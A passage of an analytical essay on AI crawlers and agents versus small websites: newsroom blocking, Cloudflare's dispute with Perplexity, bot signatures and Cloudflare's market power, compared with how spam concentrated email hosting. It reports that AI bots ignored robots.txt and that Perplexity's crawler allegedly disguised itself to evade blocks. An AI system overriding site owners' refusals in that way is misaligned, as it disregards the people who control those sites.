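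Bay City News described the choice of whether to block AI companies as a prisoner's dilemma. If it is the only newsroom to block them, a chatbot can use a competitor's report of the same council meeting, and Bay City News loses its few referrals. If every local newsroom blocks them, the companies may have to negotiate. Bay City News had no offer like News Corp's to wait for, and small outlets have no organisation that bargains for all of them.

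The newsroom chose to block the bots. On November 20, Nakashima (2026) reported in *AI bots ignored our "do not enter" sign* that the bots had disregarded the site's request to stay out and that the newsroom had found a way to stop them. Finding it took about four months at an organisation with its own developers and product managers, which a hobbyist doesn't have. The Labs had set out to get small newsrooms paid, but blocking brings in no money by itself.

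Publishers that refuse AI companies may even lose readers. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) finds that large publishers lost traffic after refusing AI crawlers in robots.txt, compared with publishers that didn't refuse them. PPC Land puts the loss at roughly 7% of weekly visits within six weeks. That is surprisingly large, because ChatGPT supplies less than 1% of the referrals that Cloudflare counts. Either refusing crawlers reduces readership in some other way, or the publishers that refused them differed from the rest in a way the comparison missed. The result concerns large publishers, so it may not apply to a newsroom like Bay City News.

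### When the program is somebody's assistant

Someone can ask an AI agent to find a route description on a walking club's site and check the bus times. The agent may open the same pages the person would have opened, which puts the same load on the club's server. Blocking such agents as scrapers would turn away the people using them, but a site that admits them would also let in any scraper that identifies itself as one.

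Many sites block or restrict AI agents. Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026) quotes an October report in The Verge on agents from Meta, OpenAI, xAI and others. Yelp admits only agents whose operators pay for its data. Delta Air Lines stops agents from booking tickets, and the banks JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab keep them out of customers' accounts for security reasons. Amazon has blocked Muse, Meta's assistant. Meta responded by arranging access for Muse with Walmart, Gap and other shops. Shopify opened its network of online shops to agents.

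Neely (2026), in *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)*, reports that Meta responded to the blocks by saying that a business that turns away an agent turns away the customer behind it. Neely thinks some of the refusals may be a negotiating position, since Yelp has already stated its condition. Others are accidents, since security systems can mistake agents for scrapers, as Parvez (2026) notes in *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*.

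These are mostly large companies protecting accounts, sales or data they can sell. The walking club has none of these, though it can still lose a visit when someone uses an agent instead.

### Cloudflare against Perplexity

The best-known argument over such programs began in August 2025, when Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of evading site owners' instructions. Cloudflare had registered new domains that no search engine had indexed and told all crawlers to stay out through robots.txt. It then asked Perplexity's service about the domains and got detailed answers about their content. Daring Fireball's *Cloudflare* (2025) quotes the company as also saying that Perplexity's crawler changed its name and network when a site blocked it. Cloudflare took Perplexity off its list of verified bots and added rules to detect the disguised requests.

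ArnoldIT's *Self-Appointed Gatekeepers and AI Wizards Clash* (2025) quotes Perplexity's answer that Cloudflare got "almost everything wrong about how modern AI assistants actually work". Perplexity said that 20 to 25 million of the disputed daily requests came from users' questions, not scraping.

Masnick sided with Perplexity over Cloudflare's test, in which Cloudflare asked the program about a particular site and it visited the site to answer. He objects to blocking tools that open a single page for a user. If sites can refuse such a tool, he argues, they could also refuse the software that reads pages aloud to blind people.

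His argument works well against the test with new domains, in which someone asked about a named site and nothing was copied in bulk. It works less well against the charge of disguise, because a site can refuse a particular human visitor, and one who returns under another name has overridden that decision. The comparison with screen readers is also imperfect, because a screen reader takes its user through the page itself, while Perplexity may give its user a summary that replaces the visit. That gives owners who need visits a better reason to refuse even one fetch for one person, which would matter little to owners worried only about server load.

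Fast Company Middle East asks whether the site or the user should have the final say. It expects more sites to put up hard paywalls if agents get the same access as their users. A rule that opens sites to every tool could therefore leave fewer pages free to read.

OpenAI has moved towards Perplexity's position. In December 2025 it removed the promise to obey robots.txt from its description of ChatGPT-User, reasoning that a fetch requested by a user isn't automated crawling, according to PPC Land. Anthropic, by contrast, promised in February 2026 that all three of its programs would obey robots.txt, including the one that acts for users.

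Where the agent runs also matters. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* explains that an agent built into a browser uses the same links, buttons and forms as its user and acts as that person. Amazon won a court order against Perplexity's shopping agent in March 2026, but an appeals panel has reasoned that Perplexity did not itself communicate with Amazon's servers, because the assistant worked through the browser on the user's computer. The panel left open cases where a company has more control over the agent. Many newer agents run on the AI company's own machines, so that reasoning may not protect them.

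### Proving who sent a request

Cryptographic signatures would let sites check the name a bot gives. A crawler's operator creates two matching keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. The crawler uses the secret key to sign details of each request, such as the site's name and an expiry time, and the site checks the signature with the published key. An impostor can't produce a valid signature without the secret key, and the expiry time limits how long a stolen signature can be used.

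A signature identifies the sender but doesn't show whether it will behave well, so the site, or its content delivery network, still needs a list of operators it trusts. Cloudflare keeps such lists, including one for what it calls signed agents. Ingram quotes the programmer Jordi Montes, who called this "an allowlist for the open web" and compared it to a border checkpoint. Ingram notes that Montes has an interest in letting AI agents in, because he runs a payment service for them. Whatever his motives, if one company keeps the list, someone who builds a new agent needs its approval to reach a large part of the web.

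A signature for a whole service also doesn't distinguish between its individual users. If 10,000 people use the same agent and one of them posts spam, the site has to tolerate the spammer or block everybody. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, describes a remedy called a Hashed User ID, a code that stands for one account without naming its owner. The site can refuse the spammer's code and keep serving the other 9,999 people. But if the code were the same on every site, sites could combine their records of that person's activity.

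A coalition is taking this work on agent identity to the IETF. An open standard would let any company check signatures, which partly answers Montes. But the coalition hasn't named its members, and a shared signature format would leave open who keeps the lists of trusted operators.

### How much of the web depends on Cloudflare

More than 20% of the web uses Cloudflare, according to PPC Land. Hogg and Hwang (2025), in *Cloudflare's Troubling Shift From Guardian to Gatekeeper*, write that the company has over 82% of the market for software that blocks bots and floods of traffic, but later write that more than 82% of the web uses it to detect bots. The second claim contradicts their own report that about 20% of all websites use Cloudflare. The market share is consistent with that report because most sites have no such service.

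Cloudflare has so many customers that its default settings affect a large part of the web. Before July 2025, it let AI crawlers in unless a site's owner objected, CJR reports, and then it switched to blocking them unless the owner allowed them. Under its August 2026 policy, it blocks AI training by default only for new customers who earn money from advertising. All other new customers start with no restrictions, so a hobbyist whose site has no advertisements has to turn blocking on.

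The same announcement introduced a feature that rewrites a site's robots.txt to match its Cloudflare settings. Cloudflare says some crawlers had used contradictions between the two as an excuse to ignore the file. The announcement also set four conditions for companies whose crawlers collect pages for both search and training. To stay unblocked on sites that refuse training, such a company must:

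1. obey a request in robots.txt not to train on the site
2. let owners opt out of AI summaries
3. show owners which pages it made available for training, along with figures on their search results
4. demonstrate in public that refusing training doesn't harm a site's ordinary search results

No major company yet provides the page-by-page account that the third condition requires, PPC Land reports. Such a report would let site owners check for the first time whether a refusal worked. Google could afford to build one, but a smaller company, such as a new search engine that also trained a model, might not. Cloudflare's threat is weakest against Google, because if Google refused, a site that enforced the rule against it could lose the source of most of its referrals.

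Hogg and Hwang object to one company making these decisions. Cloudflare decides which crawlers to list as AI bots, and it has a conflict of interest because it plans to earn money from payments between those crawlers and site owners. It has since replaced charges per crawl with payments when a page contributes to an answer. Hogg and Hwang worry that a new crawler competing with one of Cloudflare's partners could end up on the blocked list. Ingram adds the example of Kiwi Farms, a forum notorious for harassment. Cloudflare stopped protecting it, and its chief executive, Matthew Prince, called that a dangerous decision for a company in Cloudflare's position.

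A technical failure at Cloudflare can also take its customers offline. On November 18, 2025, a database change doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare's bot-detection system sends to all its servers. The larger file exceeded a limit in the software and crashed it. Many websites, including X and ChatGPT, showed errors for about three hours, and full recovery took nearly six. On December 5, a change meant to protect customers from a newly discovered security flaw disrupted about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic for 25 minutes.

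The worst periods of the two Cloudflare outages added up to about three and a half hours, or 0.04% of a year. One bad weekend of crawling could easily take a volunteer's own server down for longer. But when Cloudflare fails, many of the sites that readers could have used instead go down at the same time. The November outage began in the system that customers rely on to keep bots out.

Cloudflare responds to the gatekeeper charge by saying that it gives small sites protection they couldn't otherwise afford. Since July 2024, it has offered all customers, including non-paying ones, a simple way to block AI bots, and it says a better internet needs "a huge thriving ecosystem of independent publishers". Prince and his wife own a local newspaper in Utah, but Local News Initiative's *This tech CEO wants to save local news from the AI onslaught* (2025) reports that pleas for help from bigger publishers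 prompted the company to act on AI bots.

This defence is persuasive for owners like Ott, who have no time to maintain lists of blocked addresses. Hogg and Hwang would rather strengthen robots.txt through open standards, which would suit companies that already comply. But TollBit found in August 2026 that 15% of AI fetchers in Europe reached pages that site owners had disallowed.

Cloudflare's customers can switch to other companies that filter bots, such as Akamai, and the owner of a static site can point its domain at another server in an afternoon. But Cloudflare uses each customer's traffic to help recognise crawlers on its other customers' sites, so a smaller competitor has less evidence to work with, just as a small email provider sees less spam than Google does.

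## How spam changed who can run a mail server, and whether websites will follow

Email, like the web, runs on public protocols, and anyone may still set up a mail server. But Fenollosa (2022) argues in *After self-hosting my email for twenty-three years* that email is now an oligopoly. He had run his own server since 1999 and gave up because the big providers no longer delivered his messages.

Xavier (2024), in *An evidence-based and critical analysis of the Fediverse decentralization promises*, describes email and the web as open systems that a few large companies came to dominate. Xavier is trying to predict the future of the Fediverse, a network of independently run social-media servers, and doesn't discuss AI spam. Email is a precedent for small websites only if spam caused the concentration and websites are exposed in the same way.

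When the walking club's secretary writes to a member who uses Gmail, the club's mail server looks up the MX record of gmail.com, a public entry that names the server accepting mail for that domain. It then connects to that server and offers the message. Google can deliver the message to the inbox, put it in the spam folder, or refuse it. The club needs Google's approval to reach the member, although it can receive mail without anyone's permission.

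### One sale in twelve million messages

Spam is profitable when the average message earns more than it costs to send. In spring 2008, a team of computer scientists measured how few buyers that takes by studying Storm, a botnet, which is a network of infected computers that criminals control remotely. The researchers infiltrated the machines that passed orders to the infected computers and changed the links in spam that Storm would have sent anyway, so that the links led to harmless copies of the advertised sites. The copied pharmacy took no money and showed an error page to anyone who clicked "Checkout", so the team counted attempts to buy.

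| Stage of the pharmacy campaign | Number |
|---|---|
| Messages sent | 347.6 million |
| Messages that a recipient's mail server accepted (estimate) | 82.7 million |
| Visits to the shop | 10,522 |
| Attempts to buy | 28 |

One message in 12.4 million led to an attempted purchase. The average order was close to $100, so the 28 orders would have brought in $2,731.88 over 26 days, or $7.86 per million messages. Spammers for hire charged about $80 per million, ten times as much. The researchers suspected that Storm's owners ran the pharmacy campaign themselves, since sending an extra message from their own botnet cost almost nothing. The team had intercepted about 1.5% of the botnet and estimated that the whole network could earn roughly $3.5 million a year from pharmacy spam.

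These figures come from one botnet, and the researchers warned against applying them to other campaigns. They also thought the profit might be thin enough that better defences would hurt spammers. If filters had also stopped nine in ten of the messages that got through, revenue would have fallen to about 79 cents per million messages sent.

### Open relays, blocklists and home connections

Early mail servers forwarded messages from anyone to anyone, which helped mail cross unreliable networks. In the 1990s spammers began to exploit these open relays. A spammer could send a relay one message addressed to thousands of recipients and leave the relay's owner to pay for delivery. Administrators responded by forwarding mail only for their own users, which did honest operators little harm. Microsoft's *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines* still forbids sending mail through insecure relays.

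Administrators also began to share blocklists of network addresses that had sent spam. When a server connects, the receiving server looks up its address and can refuse the message without reading it. Researchers studying the Storm botnet checked its computers against one such list, which held four to six million addresses at a time. Of the about 41,000 infected computers that reported on their deliveries, 81% appeared on the list at some point, and most of those were already on it when the researchers first saw them receive orders.

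Blocklists work less well against a spammer who keeps getting new addresses. The researchers estimated that Storm's own spam could infect 3,500 to 8,500 more computers a day. Many mail providers stopped accepting messages from the address ranges that internet companies give to home customers, since few households run a mail server. Microsoft warns that it may refuse connections from dynamic addresses, the changing kind that most homes have.

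Refusing all mail from home connections was the first defence to shut out hobbyists as a group. Fenollosa had paid extra for a fixed IP address at home, but most servers still refused his messages. He moved his mail to a rented server, where he had different problems.

### Judging the message and the neighbours

Content filters examine the message itself. A common type learns how often each word occurs in spam and in wanted mail, then combines those frequencies for all the words in a new message to estimate the probability that it is spam. Free software does this well enough for a small server, and Fenollosa used it for years.

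A large provider has more examples of spam to learn from because millions of users report it. In the Storm study, 0.131% of the pharmacy messages got past the commercial filter that the researchers' department used. That was 19 times the share that reached the inboxes of their Gmail test accounts. The team cautioned against ranking filters based on one campaign, but economies of scale would produce a gap in Gmail's favor.

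Reading every message takes computing power, so providers also consider the sender's record. Yahoo considers the reputation of the sending address, the address's wider network, the domain and the links in the message, according to its *FAQs*. Google's *Postmaster Tools dashboards* rate senders' addresses and domains separately. If several senders share an address, each sender's behaviour affects the reputation of all of them, according to Google's *Email sender guidelines*.

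Some blocklists cover whole ranges of addresses. *Email is getting harder to self-host. Or is it?* (2024), published by APNIC, which allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, suggests that the users of nearby addresses may be a bigger obstacle for small servers than any technical requirement. In a comment below it, a reader in New Zealand says other servers refused his business's mail although its own address was clean. A blocklist had included the surrounding range of 8,192 addresses, and the internet company that ran the range blamed him. Blocking a range makes sense against spammers who rent addresses by the hundred, but it also blocks honest customers, who can't remove the spammers.

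### What SPF, DKIM and DMARC check

The original mail protocol lets a sender put any address in the From line. Three later standards allow a domain's owner to publish information that helps other servers recognise forgeries.

| Standard | What the domain's owner publishes | What the receiving server checks |
|---|---|---|
| SPF | The network addresses that may send its mail | Whether the message came from one of them |
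| DKIM | A public key | Whether the message carries a valid signature from the matching secret key and is unchanged since |
| DMARC | What to do with a message that fails | Whether the domain that passed SPF or DKIM matches the one in the From line |

The walking club might publish these two lines among its domain's public records, along with its DKIM key:

```
walkingclub.example         v=spf1 ip4:203.0.113.7 -all
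_dmarc.walkingclub.example  v=DMARC1; p=none;
```

The first line permits a single server to send the club's mail. With "p=none" in the second, the club requests no special treatment for messages that fail DMARC. It could instead write "p=quarantine" to have them sent to the spam folder, or "p=reject" to have them refused.

These checks identify the domain that sent a message, but a spammer can register a new domain and pass them all. Providers still need to know how the domain has behaved, so authentication makes a sender's reputation more important.

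The standards also caused trouble for mailing lists. A list's server resends each member's message to everyone else and often adds a footer. That server isn't in the member's SPF record, and the footer invalidates the DKIM signature, so the message can fail DMARC even though nobody forged it. Yahoo asks other providers to reject unauthenticated messages from its addresses but acknowledges that this can interfere with some long-standing uses of email.

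### The rules for bulk senders

Google and Yahoo made authentication a condition of reliable delivery in February 2024, and Microsoft followed in May 2025. All three set stricter rules for bulk senders. Yahoo limits the spam complaints a sender can receive, according to Mailgun, which sends email for other companies.

| | Google | Yahoo | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | February 1, 2024 | February 2024 | May 5, 2025 |
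| Bulk sender | About 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts | "Significant volume", with no number | More than 5,000 messages a day to Outlook.com accounts |
| Authentication | SPF, DKIM and DMARC | SPF, DKIM and DMARC | SPF, DKIM and DMARC |
| Limit on spam complaints | 0.3% | 0.3% | None stated |
| Penalty for failing authentication | Spam folder, delay or rejection | Spam folder or rejection | Junk folder, then possible rejection |

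Most of these rules don't apply to a server that sends ten messages a day, but Google still requires every sender to use SPF or DKIM, encrypt the connection, keep spam complaints below 0.3%, and publish DNS records that link the server's name to its address in both directions. Free software and hosting companies' control panels handle most of this.

Bulk-sender status is permanent, according to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*. A charity that writes to 5,000 Gmail users in one day must follow the stricter rules from then on, even if it never writes to that many again. In November 2025, Google began rejecting more of the messages that break its rules.

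The rules led many domains to publish a DMARC record, but the record often does nothing. *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* (Berezin, 2026), a study for an email-marketing company, analyses the public mail records of popular domains. Of the 458,467 domains with a DMARC record, only 46.9% asked other servers to quarantine or reject all failing messages. The most common record was the one in the club's example, "v=DMARC1; p=none;", which meets Google's minimum.

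### Why ten messages a day are too few

A small sender's problem is that a provider has little to judge it by. Providers don't publish their formulas, but a simple model shows how low volume can hurt an honest sender. Suppose a provider estimates how much of a server's mail is spam by combining the server's own record with that of its neighbours:

estimated spam share = (own spam + k × neighbours' spam share) / (own messages + k)

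The constant k determines how much weight the neighbours' record carries. If k is 1,000, the provider gives that record the same weight as 1,000 of the server's own messages. The table uses k = 1,000, counts only the past month's mail, and covers servers that never send spam.

| Messages a day | Estimate if 20% of the neighbours' mail is spam | Estimate if 1% is spam |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.4% | 0.8% |
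| 100 | 5.0% | 0.25% |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.03% |
| 5,000 | 0.1% | 0.01% |

Within a month, the biggest sender's own record counts for more than its neighbours' records, but the smallest sender's never does. A filter that distrusted every server above 3% would accept a server sending ten messages a day if it were in a good address range and distrust the same server in a bad one. Two careful hobbyists with identical settings could therefore get opposite results because of their address ranges.

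A server that sends ten messages a day sends about 36,500 in ten years. If the provider counted them all, its estimate for the server in the bad range would drop to 0.5%. Low volume is therefore a serious handicap only if providers discount old mail or block the range regardless of what each server has sent.

Each complaint also counts for more when a server sends little mail. If one of ten recipients reports a message as spam, that day's complaint rate is 10%, or 33 times Google's limit. Google calculates the rate daily but doesn't explain how it treats such small numbers.

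Small organisations also tend to send mail in bursts. A club might send three messages a day and then a newsletter to 400 members. Google advises senders instead to keep a steady rate and increase it slowly, and lets those who send daily increase it faster than those who send weekly. Yahoo warns that a sudden spike can make a sender look hacked.

When messages don't arrive, Google offers help only to bulk senders that meet all its requirements, so a hobbyist doesn't qualify. Yahoo accepts requests for help from new senders, and Microsoft accepts them from senders who follow its policies. Neither Google nor Yahoo will put anyone on an allowlist that guarantees delivery.

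### Fenollosa and the operators who carried on

Fenollosa had done what the providers ask. He set up SPF, DKIM and DMARC, joined Google's and Microsoft's programmes for senders, and scored ten out of ten on a public testing service. His server's address had sent only personal mail, and no spam, for ten years. He also tried new servers with supposedly clean addresses and wrote to blocklist operators. Big providers still put his messages in spam folders or, he says, deleted them without notice. SDF, an online community founded in 1987, had the same trouble.

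He proposed several changes:

- A first offence should bring a ban of about ten minutes, followed by a day, a week and a month for later ones.
- Blocklists should not cover whole ranges.
- Providers should send a daily notice to the operator of any server whose mail they delete.
- Honest operators should be able to prove themselves with paperwork or a fee.

Providers could send the notice with little effort, and operators would at least learn what had gone wrong. Short bans are riskier because each newly infected computer in a botnet like Storm would get several chances to send spam before a month-long ban, and the botnet's owners could keep infecting more computers. A fee would deter spammers who need many addresses, much as Something Awful's charge deters them from opening accounts.

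Fenollosa also accuses the large providers of using spam as an excuse to stifle competition, though he half-jokingly retracts part of this in a footnote. A reader of the Linux news site LWN made a similar accusation in January 2026. The providers gain customers when small servers fail, but an automatic filter designed only to stop spam could also wrongly reject their mail. Some refusals are caused by technical faults. In March 2026, Microsoft had a notice on its support site about a problem that could cause it to reject certain addresses at higher rates.

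Other operators report widely varying experiences. One, who has run a mail server for about 25 years, put off moving to a new hosting company because of stories like Fenollosa's, then moved and had no trouble. Another has delivery problems once every three or four years and usually solves them by requesting removal from a blocklist. A third had constant trouble with Gmail and Outlook despite setting up all the authentication, staying off the public blocklists and never sending bulk mail.

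LWN also runs its own mail system. One of its editors says that this brings challenges but gives the site control over its notifications and failed deliveries (daroc, 2026, *Forwarding services*). He thinks LWN may eventually need an outside company to forward its mail. Some hobbyists already pay a company to send their messages while keeping their mailboxes on their own server. They can still receive mail independently because that doesn't require another provider's approval.

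These accounts can't show how common the problem is, because people with and without trouble both choose whether to write about it. A better test would be to send the same ordinary messages from a few hundred small servers to test mailboxes at each large provider and count how many reach the inbox. Most large-scale studies instead measure who receives a domain's mail.

### Where domains get their mail

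*Who's Got Your Mail?* (Liu, Akiwate and colleagues, 2021), the most careful of these studies, followed 93,538 domains that stayed popular from 2017 to 2021. The name in a domain's MX record can be misleading, because mailhost.example.com can be a Google server under the customer's own name, so the study also used the certificate and greeting that a mail server presents when another computer connects. Over the four years, the share of domains running their own mail server fell from 11.7% to 7.9%, while the five largest companies' share rose from 40.1% to 49.0%.

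Berezin's figures are newer but cruder. In July 2026 he classified 22.4% of popular domains with mail service as self-hosted, about half the 2016 share of 44.6%. Google received mail for 21.8% of the domains and Microsoft for 16.8%, while no other named provider had more than 1.9%.

Liu's and Berezin's studies both show self-hosting declining, but Berezin's estimate of 22.4% for 2026 is probably much too high. Self-hosting did not triple from the 7.9% Liu found in 2021. Berezin identifies providers mainly by the names in MX records, so he counts some customers of hosting and filtering companies as self-hosted. When Liu and colleagues tested that method on 200 random .com domains with unique MX records, it identified the right provider for only 40%. Berezin's list of popular domains also changed in 2022.

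Google and Microsoft are less dominant outside the most popular domains. DNS Archive's *State of Email DNS 2026* (2026) covers 30 million zones (roughly equivalent to domains) and finds that about three quarters of the email-hosting market is outside Google and Microsoft. Most of these domains probably belong to small businesses that got email with their web hosting. In *From diversity to dominance*, Seijsener (2025) studied the country domains of Switzerland, Estonia, France, Sweden and Slovakia. The five largest providers handled up to 70.1% of the domains in one country, and small providers were losing market share in all five countries. But Toorop points out in *Who is "really" running email?* that the largest provider in each country was a local company.

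| Study | Domains | Self-hosted | Largest providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Popular, 2021 | 7.9% | Top five: 49.0% |
| Liu and colleagues | Random .com, 2021 | 0.3% | GoDaddy alone: 29% |
| Berezin | Popular, 2026 | 22.4% (too high) | Google and Microsoft: 38.6% |
| DNS Archive | 30 million zones, 2026 | Not separated | Google and Microsoft: about a quarter |
| Seijsener | Five European country domains | Not separated | Top five: up to 70.1% |

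All of these studies count domains, so a bank with 50,000 mailboxes counts the same as a plumber with one. Personal Gmail accounts don't add to Google's share, because they all use the domain gmail.com. Google and Microsoft therefore probably have a larger share of mailboxes than of domains.

### How much of the shift spam explains

People had reasons besides spam to leave small mail servers. Gmail launched in 2004 with a free gigabyte of storage, hundreds of times what its main rivals gave, and it worked from any browser and needed no maintenance. Businesses that pay for Google Workspace or Microsoft 365 get email along with calendars, documents and video calls, so running a separate mail server saves them little.

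In *Centralization is about Control, not Protocols*, Schulzrinne (2021) argues that most people and companies want a service but lack the skill or interest to run a system. Companies that run one for many customers have lower costs, so a few of them end up with most of the market. He points to the same pattern in search, cloud computing and mobile operating systems, which blocked mail can't explain. The Fediverse is another example. In August 2024, Xavier found 80% of its active users on 189 of its 21,146 servers.

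Between 2017 and 2021, the share of popular domains that ran their own mail servers fell by 3.8 percentage points, while the share using the five largest companies rose by 8.9. Even if every domain in that net decline had moved to one of the five, it would account for only 43% of their gain. The rest came from customers of other companies.

Among ordinary .com domains, almost none still hosted their own email. Google and Microsoft gained share there while hosting companies such as GoDaddy lost it. GoDaddy is big enough to negotiate with other mail providers, so its customers didn't leave for the reasons Fenollosa did. Some may have wanted better spam filtering, but the office software that comes with Google's and Microsoft's email is at least as likely a reason.

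Spam has a clearer role in the growth of Proofpoint and Mimecast, which customers hire for security rather than free storage. These companies filter a customer's incoming mail before passing it to the customer's mail system. By 2021 both were among the five largest companies in Liu's popular sample.

Spam and the defences against it may therefore force someone who wants to run a small mail server to give up, but they explain much less of why most people never wanted to run one. The difference matters for the web because the owners of small websites already want to publish, and many already rent their servers from a hosting company.

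### What websites share with mail servers

Spam is cheap both in email and on the web. Storm's pharmacy emails had to cost less than 0.0008 cents each to be profitable. The AI-written page in the earlier example costs 0.3 cents, hundreds of times as much, but it can attract visitors for years and doesn't need a botnet to deliver it.

Large defenders also have an advantage in both cases. Gmail, like Cloudflare, can use what it learns from one customer to protect the others. Proofpoint and Mimecast resemble Cloudflare even more closely, since they filter traffic before it reaches a server that the customer may still own. Berezin compares the concentration of email with that of content delivery networks.

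Honest newcomers have trouble proving themselves to mail providers, just as they do to search engines and open-source projects. Blocking mail and blocking web traffic also harm innocent people in similar ways. The New Zealand business lost mail because of its neighbours, and Ott lost readers when his hosting company blocked whole countries. Small operators wrongly block one another too. In LWN's *email self-hosting* (2025), a reader discussion, one participant blocks about 40,000 addresses and ranges and admits that mistakes happen. In another comment, a reader favours blocking anyone who sends spam or floods a web server with requests, along with all of that person's addresses.

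The signatures that engineers are designing for bots use the same principle as DKIM. If large sites required them, many bot operators would probably adopt them quickly but do no more than the minimum, judging by what happened with email.

### Who can turn whom away

The comparison is weaker when it comes to reaching an audience. A small mail server has to satisfy the recipient's provider. A website needs only a reader with a browser, and no company in Gmail's position has to accept the page first. (Browsers do warn people about sites known for malware or fraud.)

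| Who decides | Whom they can turn away | What the person turned away can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Mail provider | A server that sends mail to its users | Pay a company with a better reputation to send it |
| Website owner, host or content delivery network | A visitor | Try another browser or connection |
| Search engine | A website | Reach readers through links, newsletters and word of mouth |
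| Forum | A newcomer | Find a member to vouch for them, or join another forum |

The walking club has more control over how its website filters visitors than over how mail providers filter its newsletter. If the site wrongly blocks readers, the club loses them but can relax its settings once it finds out. If Gmail wrongly blocks the newsletter, the club again bears most of the loss but has no control over the filter. The club can also drop Cloudflare and serve its static pages directly, but it can't choose a different company to receive mail for subscribers who use Gmail.

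Search ranking is the closer counterpart to email deliverability. A site on the tenth page of Google's results is online but hard to find, like a message in a spam folder. Google also has more power in search than in email. It supplies most of the referrals that Cloudflare counts, but handles mail for only about a fifth of the popular domains Berezin studied. A small site that depends on search visitors may therefore be more exposed to one company's filter than a small mail server is.

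But people can reach a site without a search engine. The walking club can print its address on a poster or in a newsletter, and other clubs can link to it. If Gmail refuses a message, the sender has no other way to get it into that inbox. Search ranking is also a matter of degree and varies by query, so a site can rank badly for "hiking" and well for the name of an obscure ridge.

Forums resemble email more than static sites do, because they accept submissions from strangers. A small forum has to filter what comes in, as a mail provider does, but with far less data and staff than Gmail has. Karpiniec predicts that forums will accept logins from Facebook or Microsoft, much as companies handed their mail to specialists. A site without comments or accounts avoids the problem.

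Email has no good counterpart to AI answers. A mail provider that accepts a message normally delivers it to the recipient's mailbox, while an AI company can use a page to answer a question without sending the reader there. The history of mail servers therefore gives little guidance on whether writers will keep publishing when fewer people visit their sites.

### An open protocol with few operators

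Email survived spam. Liu and colleagues cite an estimate of close to 300 billion messages a day, and people can still write to someone who uses a different provider. Small organisations can still have their own addresses, even if another company runs the server. The walking club can keep secretary@walkingclub.example with Google, GoDaddy or a local hosting company.

Owning the domain also lets the club switch providers without changing its address. It can move its email to another provider by changing its MX record. A person with a gmail.com address can't take it to another company, which Schulzrinne considers an obstacle to competition. The club can also change its content delivery network without breaking any links, while a club that publishes only on Facebook can't keep its address if it leaves.

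The precedent therefore suggests that small sites will stay online but more of them will rely on a few companies for protection. This dependence carries risks even for owners who are satisfied with the service. Berezin warns that an outage, a new filter or a policy decision at Google or Microsoft now affects a large share of email at once, as Cloudflare's failures did for the web. Forums, wikis and archives face the most pressure to rely on these companies because they need the most defence. A static site needs much less, so its owner has less reason to move to a large company as mail operators did.

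The history of email gives little support to the more drastic forecast that small sites will disappear. Fenollosa gave up his server, but he kept his domain and went on using email. A website owner who moved behind Cloudflare would similarly give up some independence, but readers could still open the pages without an account. The web could then stay open to people while a few companies decide which crawlers, archives and AI agents can read it.

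## Which sites have closed, and which stay open

A website can block every crawler and still let anyone read it. Crawler access is part of what makes the web open, so such a site is less open than it was, but the number of sites that block AI bots doesn't measure how many have closed to human readers.

| What the owner does | Effect on crawlers | Effect on ordinary readers |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses crawlers in robots.txt | Honest ones stay away | None |
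| Blocks bots by force | The filter stops those it recognises | None, unless the filter mistakes them for bots |
| Adds a login or paywall | Most can't get in | They need an account or a subscription |
| Moves to a private platform | Most can't get in | They have to join, and may need an invitation |
| Shuts the site down | Nothing left to fetch | They need an archived copy, if there is one |

Ordinary readers lose access to pages only when a site requires a login, moves to a private platform or shuts down. Anyone can still read the stories on LocalNewsMatters.org, for example, although Nakashima's newsroom now blocks AI bots. But robots.txt refusals are by far the easiest closures to count, because the files are public and a program can collect a million of them.

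### How many sites refuse AI crawlers

In August 2023 OpenAI announced that its training crawler, GPTBot, would obey robots.txt, and site owners soon began to refuse it access. *Consent in Crisis*, a 2024 study by Longpre and colleagues, audited 14,000 websites. It found a growing number of rules against AI crawlers, along with mismatches between sites' stated policies and their technical measures, according to *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026). The 2024 study estimated that in one year new restrictions had closed off about 5% of the text in C4, a public collection that developers use to train language models, and at least 28% of the text from C4's most important and actively maintained sources.

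Later counts range from 2% to 86% because they cover different sites and different rules. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) covers the million websites that Chrome users visit most. Zyte's *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt* covers 11,100 popular sites. Zyte sells tools for scraping sites that try to prevent it, so it benefits if the web looks closed to polite crawlers. FT Strategies, a consultancy, examined 70 large publishers, chosen to show a range of practices rather than to represent the industry. The 2% figure comes from Known Agents' count of 1,000 leading English-language publishers, reported in *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* (Deck, 2026).

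| Source | Sites | What the owner refuses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | Top million, August–September 2025 | GPTBot | 10.6% |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | Top 100,000 | GPTBot | 13.4% |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | Top 1,000 | GPTBot | 25.2% |
| Zyte | 11,100 popular sites, 2026 | At least one AI crawler, by name | 12.7% |
| Zyte | The same sites | All crawlers, without naming AI ones | 27.2% |
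| FT Strategies | 70 large publishers, July 2026 | At least one AI crawler, by name, from all or part of the site | 86% |
| FT Strategies | The same publishers | GPTBot | 56% |
| Deck | 1,000 publishers, November 2026 | Every bot not on an approved list | About 2% |

Popular sites refuse AI crawlers more often than other sites do. If 13.4% of the top 100,000 refuse GPTBot and 10.6% of the whole million do, the share among the other 900,000 is (106,000 − 13,400) / 900,000, or 10.3%. However, some of Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's other figures suggest that the 10.6% counts only sites with a robots.txt file, which 55.6% of the million had. If so, the 10.3% is too high, and about 6% of all the sites refused GPTBot.

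Most small sites rank far below the top million, so none of these counts includes the walking club's site. Its owner may be less likely than a popular site's owner to refuse AI crawlers, but the hosting company's default settings could easily matter more, as they did for the artists on Carbonmade.

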